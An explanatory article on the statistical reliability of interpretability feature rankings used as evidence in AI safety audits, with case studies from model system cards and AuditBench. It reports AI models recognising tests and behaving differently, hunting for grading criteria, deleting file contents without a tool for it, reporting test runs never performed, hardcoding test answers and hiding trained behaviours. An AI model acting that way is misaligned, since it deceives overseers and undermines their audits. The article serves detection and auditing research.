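# How reliable are rankings of interpretability features as evidence in safety audits?

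## What a feature ranking is and what can change it

A feature ranking lists a language model's internal features in order of some score. Large models have too many features for anyone to read through, so researchers score all of them by computer and look only at the top ten, hundred or thousand. In a safety audit, the scores usually come from running the model on texts that test for a bad behaviour such as sabotage or blackmail, and the auditors treat the top features as clues to what happens inside the model on those texts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes rankings of this kind, and OpenAI's researchers have published others.

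The scores are measurements that depend on which texts the researchers used, how they computed the scores, and which tool they used to find the features. Changing any of these changes the order, sometimes a little and sometimes almost completely.

### Activations, features and labels

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A single number usually means little by itself. The working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that the space has room for many more directions than dimensions if the directions only have to be roughly perpendicular.

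A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. If $a$ is the activation vector at one token, the dictionary approximates it as

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot a + c_i).$$

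Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(a)$ is how active the feature is. The vectors $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ are learned in training. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature is either inactive or active to some degree. Training reduces the gap between $a$ and $\hat{a}$ while penalising the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at a time. The sums recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A ranking of the dictionary's features cannot cover anything in the remainder.

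On the token "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature represents the bridge itself. The next four represent the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The dictionary rebuilds the activation at that token by multiplying each active feature's direction by its activity and adding up the results. Sorting the features by activity is about the simplest way to rank them.

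Training produces features as directions with index numbers, so researchers have to name them afterwards. They look at the texts on which a feature is most active and check which output tokens its direction makes more likely. Since nobody can do this by hand for a million features, they usually give the top texts to another language model and ask for a short description. These methods sometimes suggest different names. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a feature whose output tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", while GPT-5 summarised its top texts as long-form political argumentation. They chose "provocative" after also reading what the model wrote when they steered it by adding the feature's direction while it was running. If this feature were at the top of an audit's list, readers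 would probably draw different conclusions depending on whether it was called "political argumentation" or "provocative", although the direction and its score would be the same.

Most audits use "feature" for both the learned unit and the property of the model that the unit may capture, as does the text below. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reserves "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the property. An audit can also rank neurons instead of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the model's own MLP layers (the feed-forward part of the network) are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A ranking of neurons has most of the same problems, except those that come from training a dictionary.

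### Four scores

The easiest score to compute is the activation difference, which is how much more active a feature is in one model than in another. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used it to compare models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on harmless advice from the same field. For a prompt $p$ with $T$ tokens, and a set of $n$ prompts,

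$$Z_i(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(a_t), \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\left[Z_i^{\text{harmful}}(p) - Z_i^{\text{harmless}}(p)\right].$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means that the feature became more active, but the feature may have nothing to do with the change in behaviour.

For that one needs an intervention. The ablation effect is the change in the model's output when researchers remove a feature. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's version they replace the activation along the feature's direction with its average $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$ over many prompts, and measure the loss $L$ on a given completion (the lower the loss, the more probable the completion):

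$$E_{i,t} = L^{\text{replaced}}_{i,t} - L^{\text{intact}}.$$

The first term is the loss after the replacement for feature $i$ at token $t$, and the second is the loss of the untouched model. A positive value means the feature was making the completion more likely. Computing this for every feature takes a lot of compute, because each feature needs its own run of the model and the dictionaries typically have two million features.

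Attribution estimates the same quantity from a gradient, which one backward pass supplies for all features at once. With $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$, the first-order estimate is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The first bracket is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction, and the second is the activation's distance from its mean along that direction. If the slope is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above its mean, then $\delta = 0.6$, so removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. This estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly constant over those 3 units. A feature scores near zero if the output doesn't depend on it, even if it is very active, or if its activation is at its mean, even if it can strongly affect the output. To focus on one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the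 attribution for a completion without the behaviour from the attribution for one with it, and average the difference over many such pairs.

Interpretability ratings measure something else altogether: how well a description fits the feature. One language model writes an explanation and another uses it to predict where the feature will be active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, study four versions. In "simulation" the rating is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{f}_i$ and the real ones,

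$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{f}_i, f_i)}{\mathrm{SD}(\hat{f}_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(f_i)}.$$

In "detection", the second model sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The rating is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Fuzzing" does the same for marked tokens within a passage, and "purity" measures whether high activations occur only for the explained concept. A feature for colons could score very well on all four measures even though it is of no interest to an auditor.

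The choice of score can change a ranking a great deal. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, which was among the five with the largest ablation effects, ranked 70th by activation, and the one for California ranked 97th. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. Across their case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8 (with zero instead of the mean as the baseline), so attribution is a decent shortcut, but the top few places can still differ between the two rankings.

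### From prompts to a top-k list

Vetter and colleagues use a fairly typical procedure. They run both fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They take the activations at the layer the dictionary was made for, drop the system prompt tokens, and convert the rest into feature activities. Then they average over tokens and prompts, subtract one model's averages from the other's, and sort the features by the difference. Out of 131,000 features (262,000 for the largest model), they keep the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most. The procedure follows Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, who kept 1,000 candidates out of 2.1 million.

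After the sorting, Vetter and colleagues made a second selection by hand. Most of the top 200 features had no visible connection to alignment and concerned things like the structure of the conversation or particular tokens. The researchers therefore read the labels and prioritized those about jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar topics, which left around 30 candidates per model for further testing. Someone who sees only these 30 can easily forget that a person chose them for their suggestive labels.

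Small decisions in the pipeline also affect the ranking. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares an ordinary dictionary with one trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. For a wrong answer to a simple number puzzle, the ordinary dictionary's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged dictionary's top feature was about incorrect answers in number puzzles. An auditor looking for errors would much prefer the turn-averaged list, but might never see it if the pipeline worked token by token.

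### Where chance and choice come in

Prompts are the most obvious source of variation, since a different set of 44 would give different average scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) formally treats a component's average score on a finite set of inputs as an estimate of its true average over all inputs of the relevant kind.

If the score also uses the model's answers, sampling them adds a second source of randomness, because the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Dupre la Tour and Mossing relied on this variation to collect 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to identical prompts for one case study. Scores computed on the prompt text alone are not affected by it.

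A feature's score depends on both chance and the choices made in the scoring pipeline. For interpretability ratings, van der Ben and colleagues vary the corpus, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation. The draw is pure chance, while the explaining model is a choice that another team could reasonably have made differently. The corpus is harder to classify, because a feature that is active on web pages but not on code may deserve different ratings on the two.

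A ranking can also change with the dictionary's seed, the random starting point of its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. A feature may therefore have no counterpart in the new dictionary to score, which is a different problem from a noisy score. Some features are more likely to reappear than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in another run, and use it to separate stable features from unstable ones.

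Finally, the model snapshot is one of many that training could have produced. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same random seed, so strictly speaking their rankings describe those models. Whether this is a weakness depends on the claim. An auditor deciding about one model before its release doesn't need to average over other snapshots, but a researcher who says that harmful fine-tuning in general strengthens a certain feature needs several fine-tuning runs.

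### Standard error, and the parallel with genetics

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the average a researcher computed and the average that unlimited prompts would give. If a feature's value varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation $s$, and the $n$ prompts are independent, the variances add up to $ns^2$ for the sum. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $s^2/n$, so

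$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $s = 0.4$ and 44 prompts, the standard error is about 0.06. Halving it requires 176 prompts, four times as many. Tokens can't substitute for prompts, because the tokens within one prompt are far from independent. For an activation difference, $s$ should be the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences between the two models.

Suppose that two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.06 and independent errors. Scores from a fresh set of prompts would put them in the wrong order about four times in ten. Noise on this scale is realistic. In the small model GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact causal effect of a connection between components often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean, and that the standard deviation of a gradient-based estimate was often larger than its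 mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, 44 prompts give a standard error of 15% of the score and 10 prompts give 32%. Features whose errors happened to be positive are also more likely to rank near the top, so the top scores tend to be too high (the winner's curse).

More prompts help with only part of this. With $m$ sampled completions for each of $n$ prompts, the variance of a score is roughly

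$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{completion}}}{nm} + \sigma^2_{\text{pipeline}}.$$

The last term comes from choices that apply to every prompt, such as the ablation baseline, and it doesn't change as $n$ grows. The formula doesn't include the dictionary's seed, because changing the seed changes which features there are to score.

Geneticists have worked with a very similar kind of list for about two decades. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests genetic variants across all the chromosomes, one at a time, for association with a trait such as height or a disease. *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* puts the number of variants in the millions. Each variant gets an effect estimate and a standard error, much as a feature gets a score. The individual effects are often small, as *Utilising genomic association data for causal inference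 in anorexia nervosa* notes, and an ordinary significance threshold is useless with so many candidates, because at $p < 0.05$ a million variants with no effect would still yield about 50,000 hits. *Using omics approaches to understand pulmonary diseases* explains that the usual threshold is therefore 0.05 divided by a million, or $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Feature rankings are similar. In Vetter and colleagues' models, only 7–27% of features moved at all, a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift, and the further work focused on the top of the list. But they ranked the features by average shift alone, without using standard errors or setting a threshold that a feature had to pass.

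## How published audits have used feature rankings

Whether a feature ranking needs standard errors depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Auditors draw at least four different conclusions from feature rankings, and any one can be true while the others are false. The first task is therefore to write down what the ranking is supposed to show, before looking at any scores.

### Four claims

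Whether a feature ranks first, or in the top ten, depends on the other features' scores as much as on its own. If the tenth and fortieth features have nearly the same score, a slightly different set of prompts could swap them, even though both scores were close to accurate.

A claim about size concerns how large a feature's score is, for instance that a feature became twice as active during training. Features often rank first partly by luck, so such a claim can be badly wrong for the top feature even if it is accurate for the one ranked fortieth.

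A claim about composition is that features of some kind, such as features about deception, dominate the list. No single feature has to keep its place for this to be true, which makes it sturdier than a claim about rank. But somebody has to decide which features belong to the kind, and the count needs something to compare it with. If $T_k$ is the top-k list, and $C$ is the set of features of that kind among all $N$ features in the dictionary, the obvious comparison is between

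$$\frac{|T_k \cap C|}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|C|}{N}.$$

If only one feature in a thousand is about deception, finding three deception features in a top ten is striking. It is much less so if the same three appear in the top ten for cooking recipes, so an auditor should also rank features on some harmless texts.

A claim about absence is that no worrying kind of feature appears. This is a claim about the features below the cut-off, often more than a million, whose labels nobody has read. Of the four claims, it is the most reassuring for a safety audit and the hardest to support.

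### The top-ten lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the model during post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained one dictionary on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. Then they ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of texts and ranked the features by how much their activation had increased. The published table lists ten features for each of six datasets, from a dictionary that must have more than a million, since one feature has the index number 1,016,802.

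Four of the six datasets test for misaligned behaviour. One contains "synthetic honeypots", machine-written scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has a chance to misbehave. The other three concern blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. The remaining two datasets are a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a control set of ordinary chat questions.

Anthropic's main finding was that several features related to fake or fictional content were in the top ten for the misalignment tests. The researchers took this as a sign that recognition of tests had become more prominent inside the model. That would be a problem for the audit, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The first four rows below are the features the researchers singled out, and the last two are other features from the same lists.

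| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

"Fake or suspicious content" has the strongest support because it ranks in the top five on all four lists. The lists come from four sets of prompts, so they amount to an informal replication, although all four use the same dictionary and the same two snapshots. "Fictional content and entities" appears only on the blackmail list, in seventh place. The table has no scores or intervals on the ranks, so a reader can't tell whether the seventh feature is well ahead of the seventieth or practically tied with it.

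The finding is weaker than it may sound as a description of what the lists contain, though Anthropic did write "several", not "most". The four chosen features fill ten of the forty places across the four lists. Features for document formatting, code syntax and fragments of words fill about fourteen, depending on how one counts entries like "Quantitative data in structured business documents". "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" fills three, including first place for financial crimes. This may be because a roleplay feature responds to any invented scenario, which would support Anthropic's reading. But someone with a different theory of the model could just as easily cite the same result as evidence for it.

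The counts also depend on the labels. An automatic pipeline wrote most of them. In the table, an asterisk marks the five features whose labels people later replaced by hand, which are the four that Anthropic singled out and the roleplay feature. The feature labeled "Machine-generated text" is active on text that looks synthetic, boilerplate or nonsensical, and its direction makes the token "lorem" more likely, as in the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". "Placeholder and boilerplate text" would also have been a fair label. With that label, three of the forty places would move from fakery to formatting, making the count seven against seventeen.

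The results on harmless texts support Anthropic's case somewhat. Feature activity changed very little on documents like those used in pretraining. It changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in features for chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". None of the six features in the table above is in the top ten for the chat questions or for sycophancy. This doesn't quite show that they increased less there, since a feature can miss a top ten because others increased more. Anthropic's plot of the average activity of its four features on eight datasets, before and after, is the better comparison.

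The researchers measured feature activity on the prompts alone for the honeypots, but included the model's answers for the other three misalignment tests. The final model sometimes remarks in its answers that a scenario looks like a test, and a feature for fake content would naturally be active on such a remark. These remarks could explain the feature's high rank on the list for the other tests, but not on the honeypot list. However, the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise their style. The card mentions no such resemblance for the other three tests. Finding the same feature near the top of both lists is therefore better evidence than either list alone.

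Anthropic also ranked the largest decreases. It highlighted one feature for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and another for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs, and took their decline as a hint that the model really had become more aligned. But it included no top-ten table for the decreases, so readers can't see what else was on those lists.

In the same analysis, Anthropic wrote that none of the features that changed over training were related to deception or secrecy, but added that the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not rule deception out. This finding also depends heavily on how the features were labeled. The feature labeled "Fake or suspicious content" is active around false statements and makes the tokens "fake" and "fraud" more likely, so another person might well have classified it as related to deception.

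### OpenAI's two top-100 lists

Dupre la Tour and Mossing asked the narrower question of which features push a model toward one particular bad behaviour. One case study used 35 pairs of bad and acceptable answers for a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The other used 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They kept the top 100 features ranked by attribution difference, which is one in 20,000 for a dictionary of the size they typically used.

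Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so whatever they have in common should mostly cancel out, and averaging over tokens and prompts further reduces the noise. If a score's standard deviation from pair to pair is $s$, the standard error of its average is about $0.17s$ with 35 independent pairs and $0.08s$ with 148. The order of the 148-pair list should therefore be much more reliable, but readers can't check this because neither list comes with intervals.

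For comparison, the researchers also listed the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. When they steered with features from each list, more of those from the attribution list changed the behaviour. This didn't surprise them, and they expect activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once. Sonnet 4.5's post-training was surely broad in this sense, and Anthropic ranked features by activation difference. The many colons and code fragments in its lists are about what one would expect if the researchers' prediction is right.

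In the health case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing claim that many of the top features are related to misalignment. As evidence, they give the output tokens that a feature's direction most resembles, such as "outrage" for the top feature, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth. They do this for nine of the first fifteen features, though some of the tokens, like "alarm" and "pathetic", are merely negative words. The claim is quite plausible, but they don't report how many random features would have equally sinister tokens, so readers have no baseline to judge it by.

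The same feature, which the researchers named "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both case studies, although the prompts and behaviours were different. A feature that ranked first only because of which 35 pairs were drawn would be very unlikely to do so again among some two million candidates, so this is much better evidence for a claim about rank than a single list could be. The match could still arise because both rankings compare bad answers with acceptable ones, and an inflammatory tone may separate the two in many settings. The agreement also concerns only one feature, and the researchers don't report how many of the other 99 the two attribution lists share.

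### From ranking features to flagging transcripts

In April 2026 Anthropic described a rather different use of features in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Instead of asking which features had changed most, the researchers drew up a list of concepts largely in advance, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for the concepts, and these served to find the matching features. The researchers then sampled transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activity anywhere in the transcript,

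$$M_i(x) = \max_t f_i(a_t),$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of transcript $x$. They flagged the transcript if $M_i(x)$ was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a collection of transcripts that provides the normal range.

A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed the clusters where the feature was active for an unremarkable reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. People then read the most worrying clusters. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work, which it found. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so.

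This procedure supports the claim that a certain feature was unusually active at a certain point in a transcript, rather than that it ranked first out of a million, and anyone with the transcript can look at what the model was doing there. But researchers now select extreme transcripts instead of extreme features, so the cut-off is best understood as a way of deciding which transcripts to read. About 1% of ordinary transcripts will exceed the cut-off for any one feature. With fifty independent features, around 39% would exceed at least one cut-off, since $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$. Long transcripts also have more tokens, and so more chances of a high maximum, unless the calibration transcripts are equally long.

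Anthropic also did not choose every feature on the list beforehand. The researchers added notable features they had come across while studying individual transcripts, and in some of the card's other investigations they used attribution to find causally important features. To judge how surprising a flag is, a reader would need to know which features were on the list from the start.

Anthropic moved further from feature lists in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, which has no feature ranking in its section on model internals. The main tool in that section is the natural language autoencoder, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in May. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, another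 tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and the two are trained together. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote, in transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one coding session, the model reported results from test runs it had never carried out, while the descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

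*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, from a similar pipeline that adds a numerical score. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how clearly the readouts link a state, such as awareness of being tested, to something the audited model does. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

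A percentage of transcripts measures how often something occurs, and its sampling error is much easier to calculate than a rank's. With 500 independent transcripts per model, for instance, the difference between 43% and 36% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. However, the new tools' written descriptions of activations can contain invented details, a weakness that feature rankings don't have. Anthropic warns of this in the Mythos Preview card and puts more trust in a concept that recurs across several tokens. Rankings are still used elsewhere, as in Vetter and colleagues' work on fine-tuned models.

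### Rankings as a source of hypotheses

These criticisms may hold rankings to the wrong standard, since researchers often treat the list as a set of leads. Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank features because steering with all of them would be impractical, then use steering to determine which ones matter. Anthropic recommends combining comparisons of snapshots with interventions and with tests of whether a feature predicts behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their audit findings as case studies and check them with independent methods. If the list is only a set of leads, ranking a feature seventh when it belongs in thirtieth place does little harm, because the audit loses only an afternoon on a failed experiment.

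The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows how this can work. Its conclusion was that the model increasingly represented the test scenarios as artificial and that this influenced some of its behaviour. The top-ten table was one piece of evidence among several. During training, the model had begun to say more often that it was being tested. The researchers also exaggerated the difference between the final model and an earlier one by changing the logits, the numbers from which a model picks its next token:

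$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the final model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ counts the difference twice. On the honeypots, amplification made the model point out more often that it was being tested, and often earlier in its answer. Steering against directions related to test recognition reduced such remarks and, in some scenarios, increased misaligned actions.

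Finally, the researchers checked whether the four features from the table predicted misaligned answers when nobody interfered with the model. They had the earlier snapshot answer each of 100 honeypot prompts ten times, because the final model produced too few answers without a remark about testing. Among the answers without such a remark, the features' activity separated misaligned from aligned ones slightly better than chance, and Anthropic stresses that the effect was weak.

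This agreement is stronger evidence if the methods are independent. The model's own remarks and the amplified logits don't involve the dictionary. For the steering, the researchers added six features found in other ways and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. The prediction test is less independent because it used features selected from the ranking and again relied on honeypots. Still, the conclusion about test recognition would hold without the top-ten table, so the defence succeeds here.

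Follow-up experiments can rule out features that a ranking wrongly included, but they can't support claims of absence because they don't test the features it missed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make this point about OpenAI's own earlier method, which ranked features by activation difference and then steered with the top ones. The features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the most important ones may never reach the steering stage. If an auditor reports that no deception feature surfaced, agreement among several methods about the features that did surface isn't evidence that none exists.

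The defence also assumes that rankings are good at producing hypotheses, which can be tested. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and finished with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in some runs it had an additional tool. There were 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

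One of the tools gave the agent a ranked list of features. It ran the model on 50 fixed, generic prompts and kept the 50 most active features at every token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed features about syntax and other low-level matters, and rated how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped tokens rated below 0.4, on the assumption that an incoherent set of features is probably noise. The agent received the remaining features with their labels.

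The feature list provided little benefit for any type of model. An agent that could only chat found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The feature list had one clear success. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent was right in 1 of 16 runs without the list and in 8 of 16 with it, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. If the list made no difference, a gap at least that wide in its favour would occur in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to highlight from a large set of results, and the model was one of the twelve they had used to tune their tools, including the 0.4 threshold. With two of the tools that don't look inside the model, the agent was right in 15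 of 16 runs.

In the same study, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The tool found a relevant feature, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents saw it but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for hardcoded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. This weakens the defence, because in a real audit nobody knows the behaviour beforehand.

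A stronger agent might have made the connection. The tool was also at a disadvantage compared with the rankings from Anthropic and OpenAI, because it sorted features by their activity in one model without subtracting their activity in an unmodified model. It also used generic prompts that might never trigger the hidden behaviour. Better-chosen prompts could have given the agent a more useful list.

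## Does the top of the list return with new prompts or a new pipeline?

Each top-ten list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from one set of prompts, and another set might have produced a different list. Auditors usually can't write hundreds of new scenarios to find out, but they can learn a good deal from the prompts they have. A feature whose score varies a lot from prompt to prompt is more likely to change rank when the prompts change.

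### Redrawing the prompts

The usual tool for this is the bootstrap, which treats the available prompts as a stand-in for all the prompts the auditor could have used. With $n$ prompts it works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the original $n$, with replacement. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Recompute the score of every feature on the drawn prompts and sort the features again.
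3. Record the new top-k list.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and compute how often each feature made the list.

If $T_k^{(b)}$ is the list from repetition $b$ and there are $B$ repetitions, the inclusion rate of feature $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left[i \in T_k^{(b)}\right].$$

If a feature needs a score of about 0.28 to make the top ten and the standard errors are 0.06, a feature scoring 0.30 would make the list in about 63% of the repetitions, and one scoring 0.45 in nearly all of them. For a claim about the list's composition, the auditor can instead count the deception features in each of the $B$ lists.

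The second step has to cover all features, because a feature in fortieth place may move into the top ten. Most scores are averages over prompts, so an auditor who has stored one number per feature and prompt only needs to average those numbers again, without running the model. For a million features and 44 prompts, that is 44 million numbers.

The auditor should redraw whole prompts rather than individual tokens. Tokens within a prompt aren't independent, so redrawing them individually would make almost any ranking look stable. For the same reason, if 44 prompts came from eight templates, the auditor should redraw the templates. Each redrawn prompt should keep everything that belongs to it, such as the model's sampled answers or the two completions in a pair.

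*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) follows this rule for models that control robots. The researchers redrew whole robot runs within each task 1,000 times, so every task kept its share of the data. In another version, they also repeated the earlier step that grouped events into clusters. Any step that uses the data should be repeated with each redraw, including an automatic filter that removes features about syntax.

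The bootstrap tends to overstate how stable the list is, because it reuses the prompts that produced the original list. If a million features all had the same true score, the top ten would be there by chance. With independent, normally distributed errors, a bootstrap list would nonetheless contain, on average, about 0.6 of a feature from the original ten, while lists from two separate sets of prompts would share only 0.0001. A low inclusion rate is therefore clear evidence that the list is unstable, but a high rate is weaker evidence that it is stable. The auditor can also split the prompts randomly into two halves, rank the features on each half and compare the lists. The halves share no prompts, but each has only half the data, so this check tends to understate how stable the full list is.

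### Which changes should make no difference

Two lists may differ because of noise or because of a real difference between the texts. A list is unreliable if it depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the random draw of example texts in van der Ben and colleagues' work. But if the auditor replaces blackmail scenarios with financial crimes, some features may drop out because they are specific to blackmail, so the auditor should report the results for each kind of scenario separately.

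Rewording a prompt can affect some dictionaries more than expected, even when the meaning stays the same and the change seems arbitrary. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature just above this cut-off can drop to zero after a small rewording, even if the model's activations have barely changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds that this happens systematically, mostly to rare features. Many of the features that interest a safety auditor are presumably rare, so a feature's absence after rewording may be due to the dictionary rather than the model.

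Choices in the pipeline, such as the ablation baseline or the model that writes the explanations, have no natural probability distribution to sample from, so the auditor can choose a few reasonable versions in advance, run all of them, and report which features appear on every list. Retraining the dictionary is a bigger change. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features appear in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

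### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure is the number of features $s$ that two top-k lists share. The Jaccard index divides this by the number of different features on the two lists together:

$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}.$$

The Jaccard index is 0 if two lists have no features in common and 1 if they contain the same features in any order. It falls faster than the number of shared features, so two top-ten lists that share nine features have an index of 0.82, and two that share seven have an index of 0.54.

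Each feature on the first list has a chance of $k/N$ of being on a random second list from $N$ candidates, so two random lists share $k^2/N$ features on average. The corresponding Jaccard index is roughly $k/(2N-k)$. Lift is the observed Jaccard index divided by this chance value. It allows comparisons between experiments with somewhat different numbers of candidates, but it becomes very misleading when $N$ is large:

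| Two top-ten lists | 250 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features expected by chance | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Lift if they share one feature | 2.6 | about 10,500 |
| Lift if they share nine features | 40 | about 164,000 |

With about a million candidates, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift of 10,500, meaning they overlap 10,500 times more than chance. This rules out that both lists are random, which nobody seriously believed, and the shared feature could be one for line breaks, which could appear on any pair of lists. Even with few candidates, a lift can make the agreement sound better than it is. Van der Ben and colleagues accept a lift of 2 as a pass, which for two top tens from 250 candidates means sharing about 0.8 features. Readers learn more from a plain count of shared features, such as "seven of ten".

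Rank correlation has a different problem. Spearman's version uses the number of places $d_i$ by which each feature moves:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

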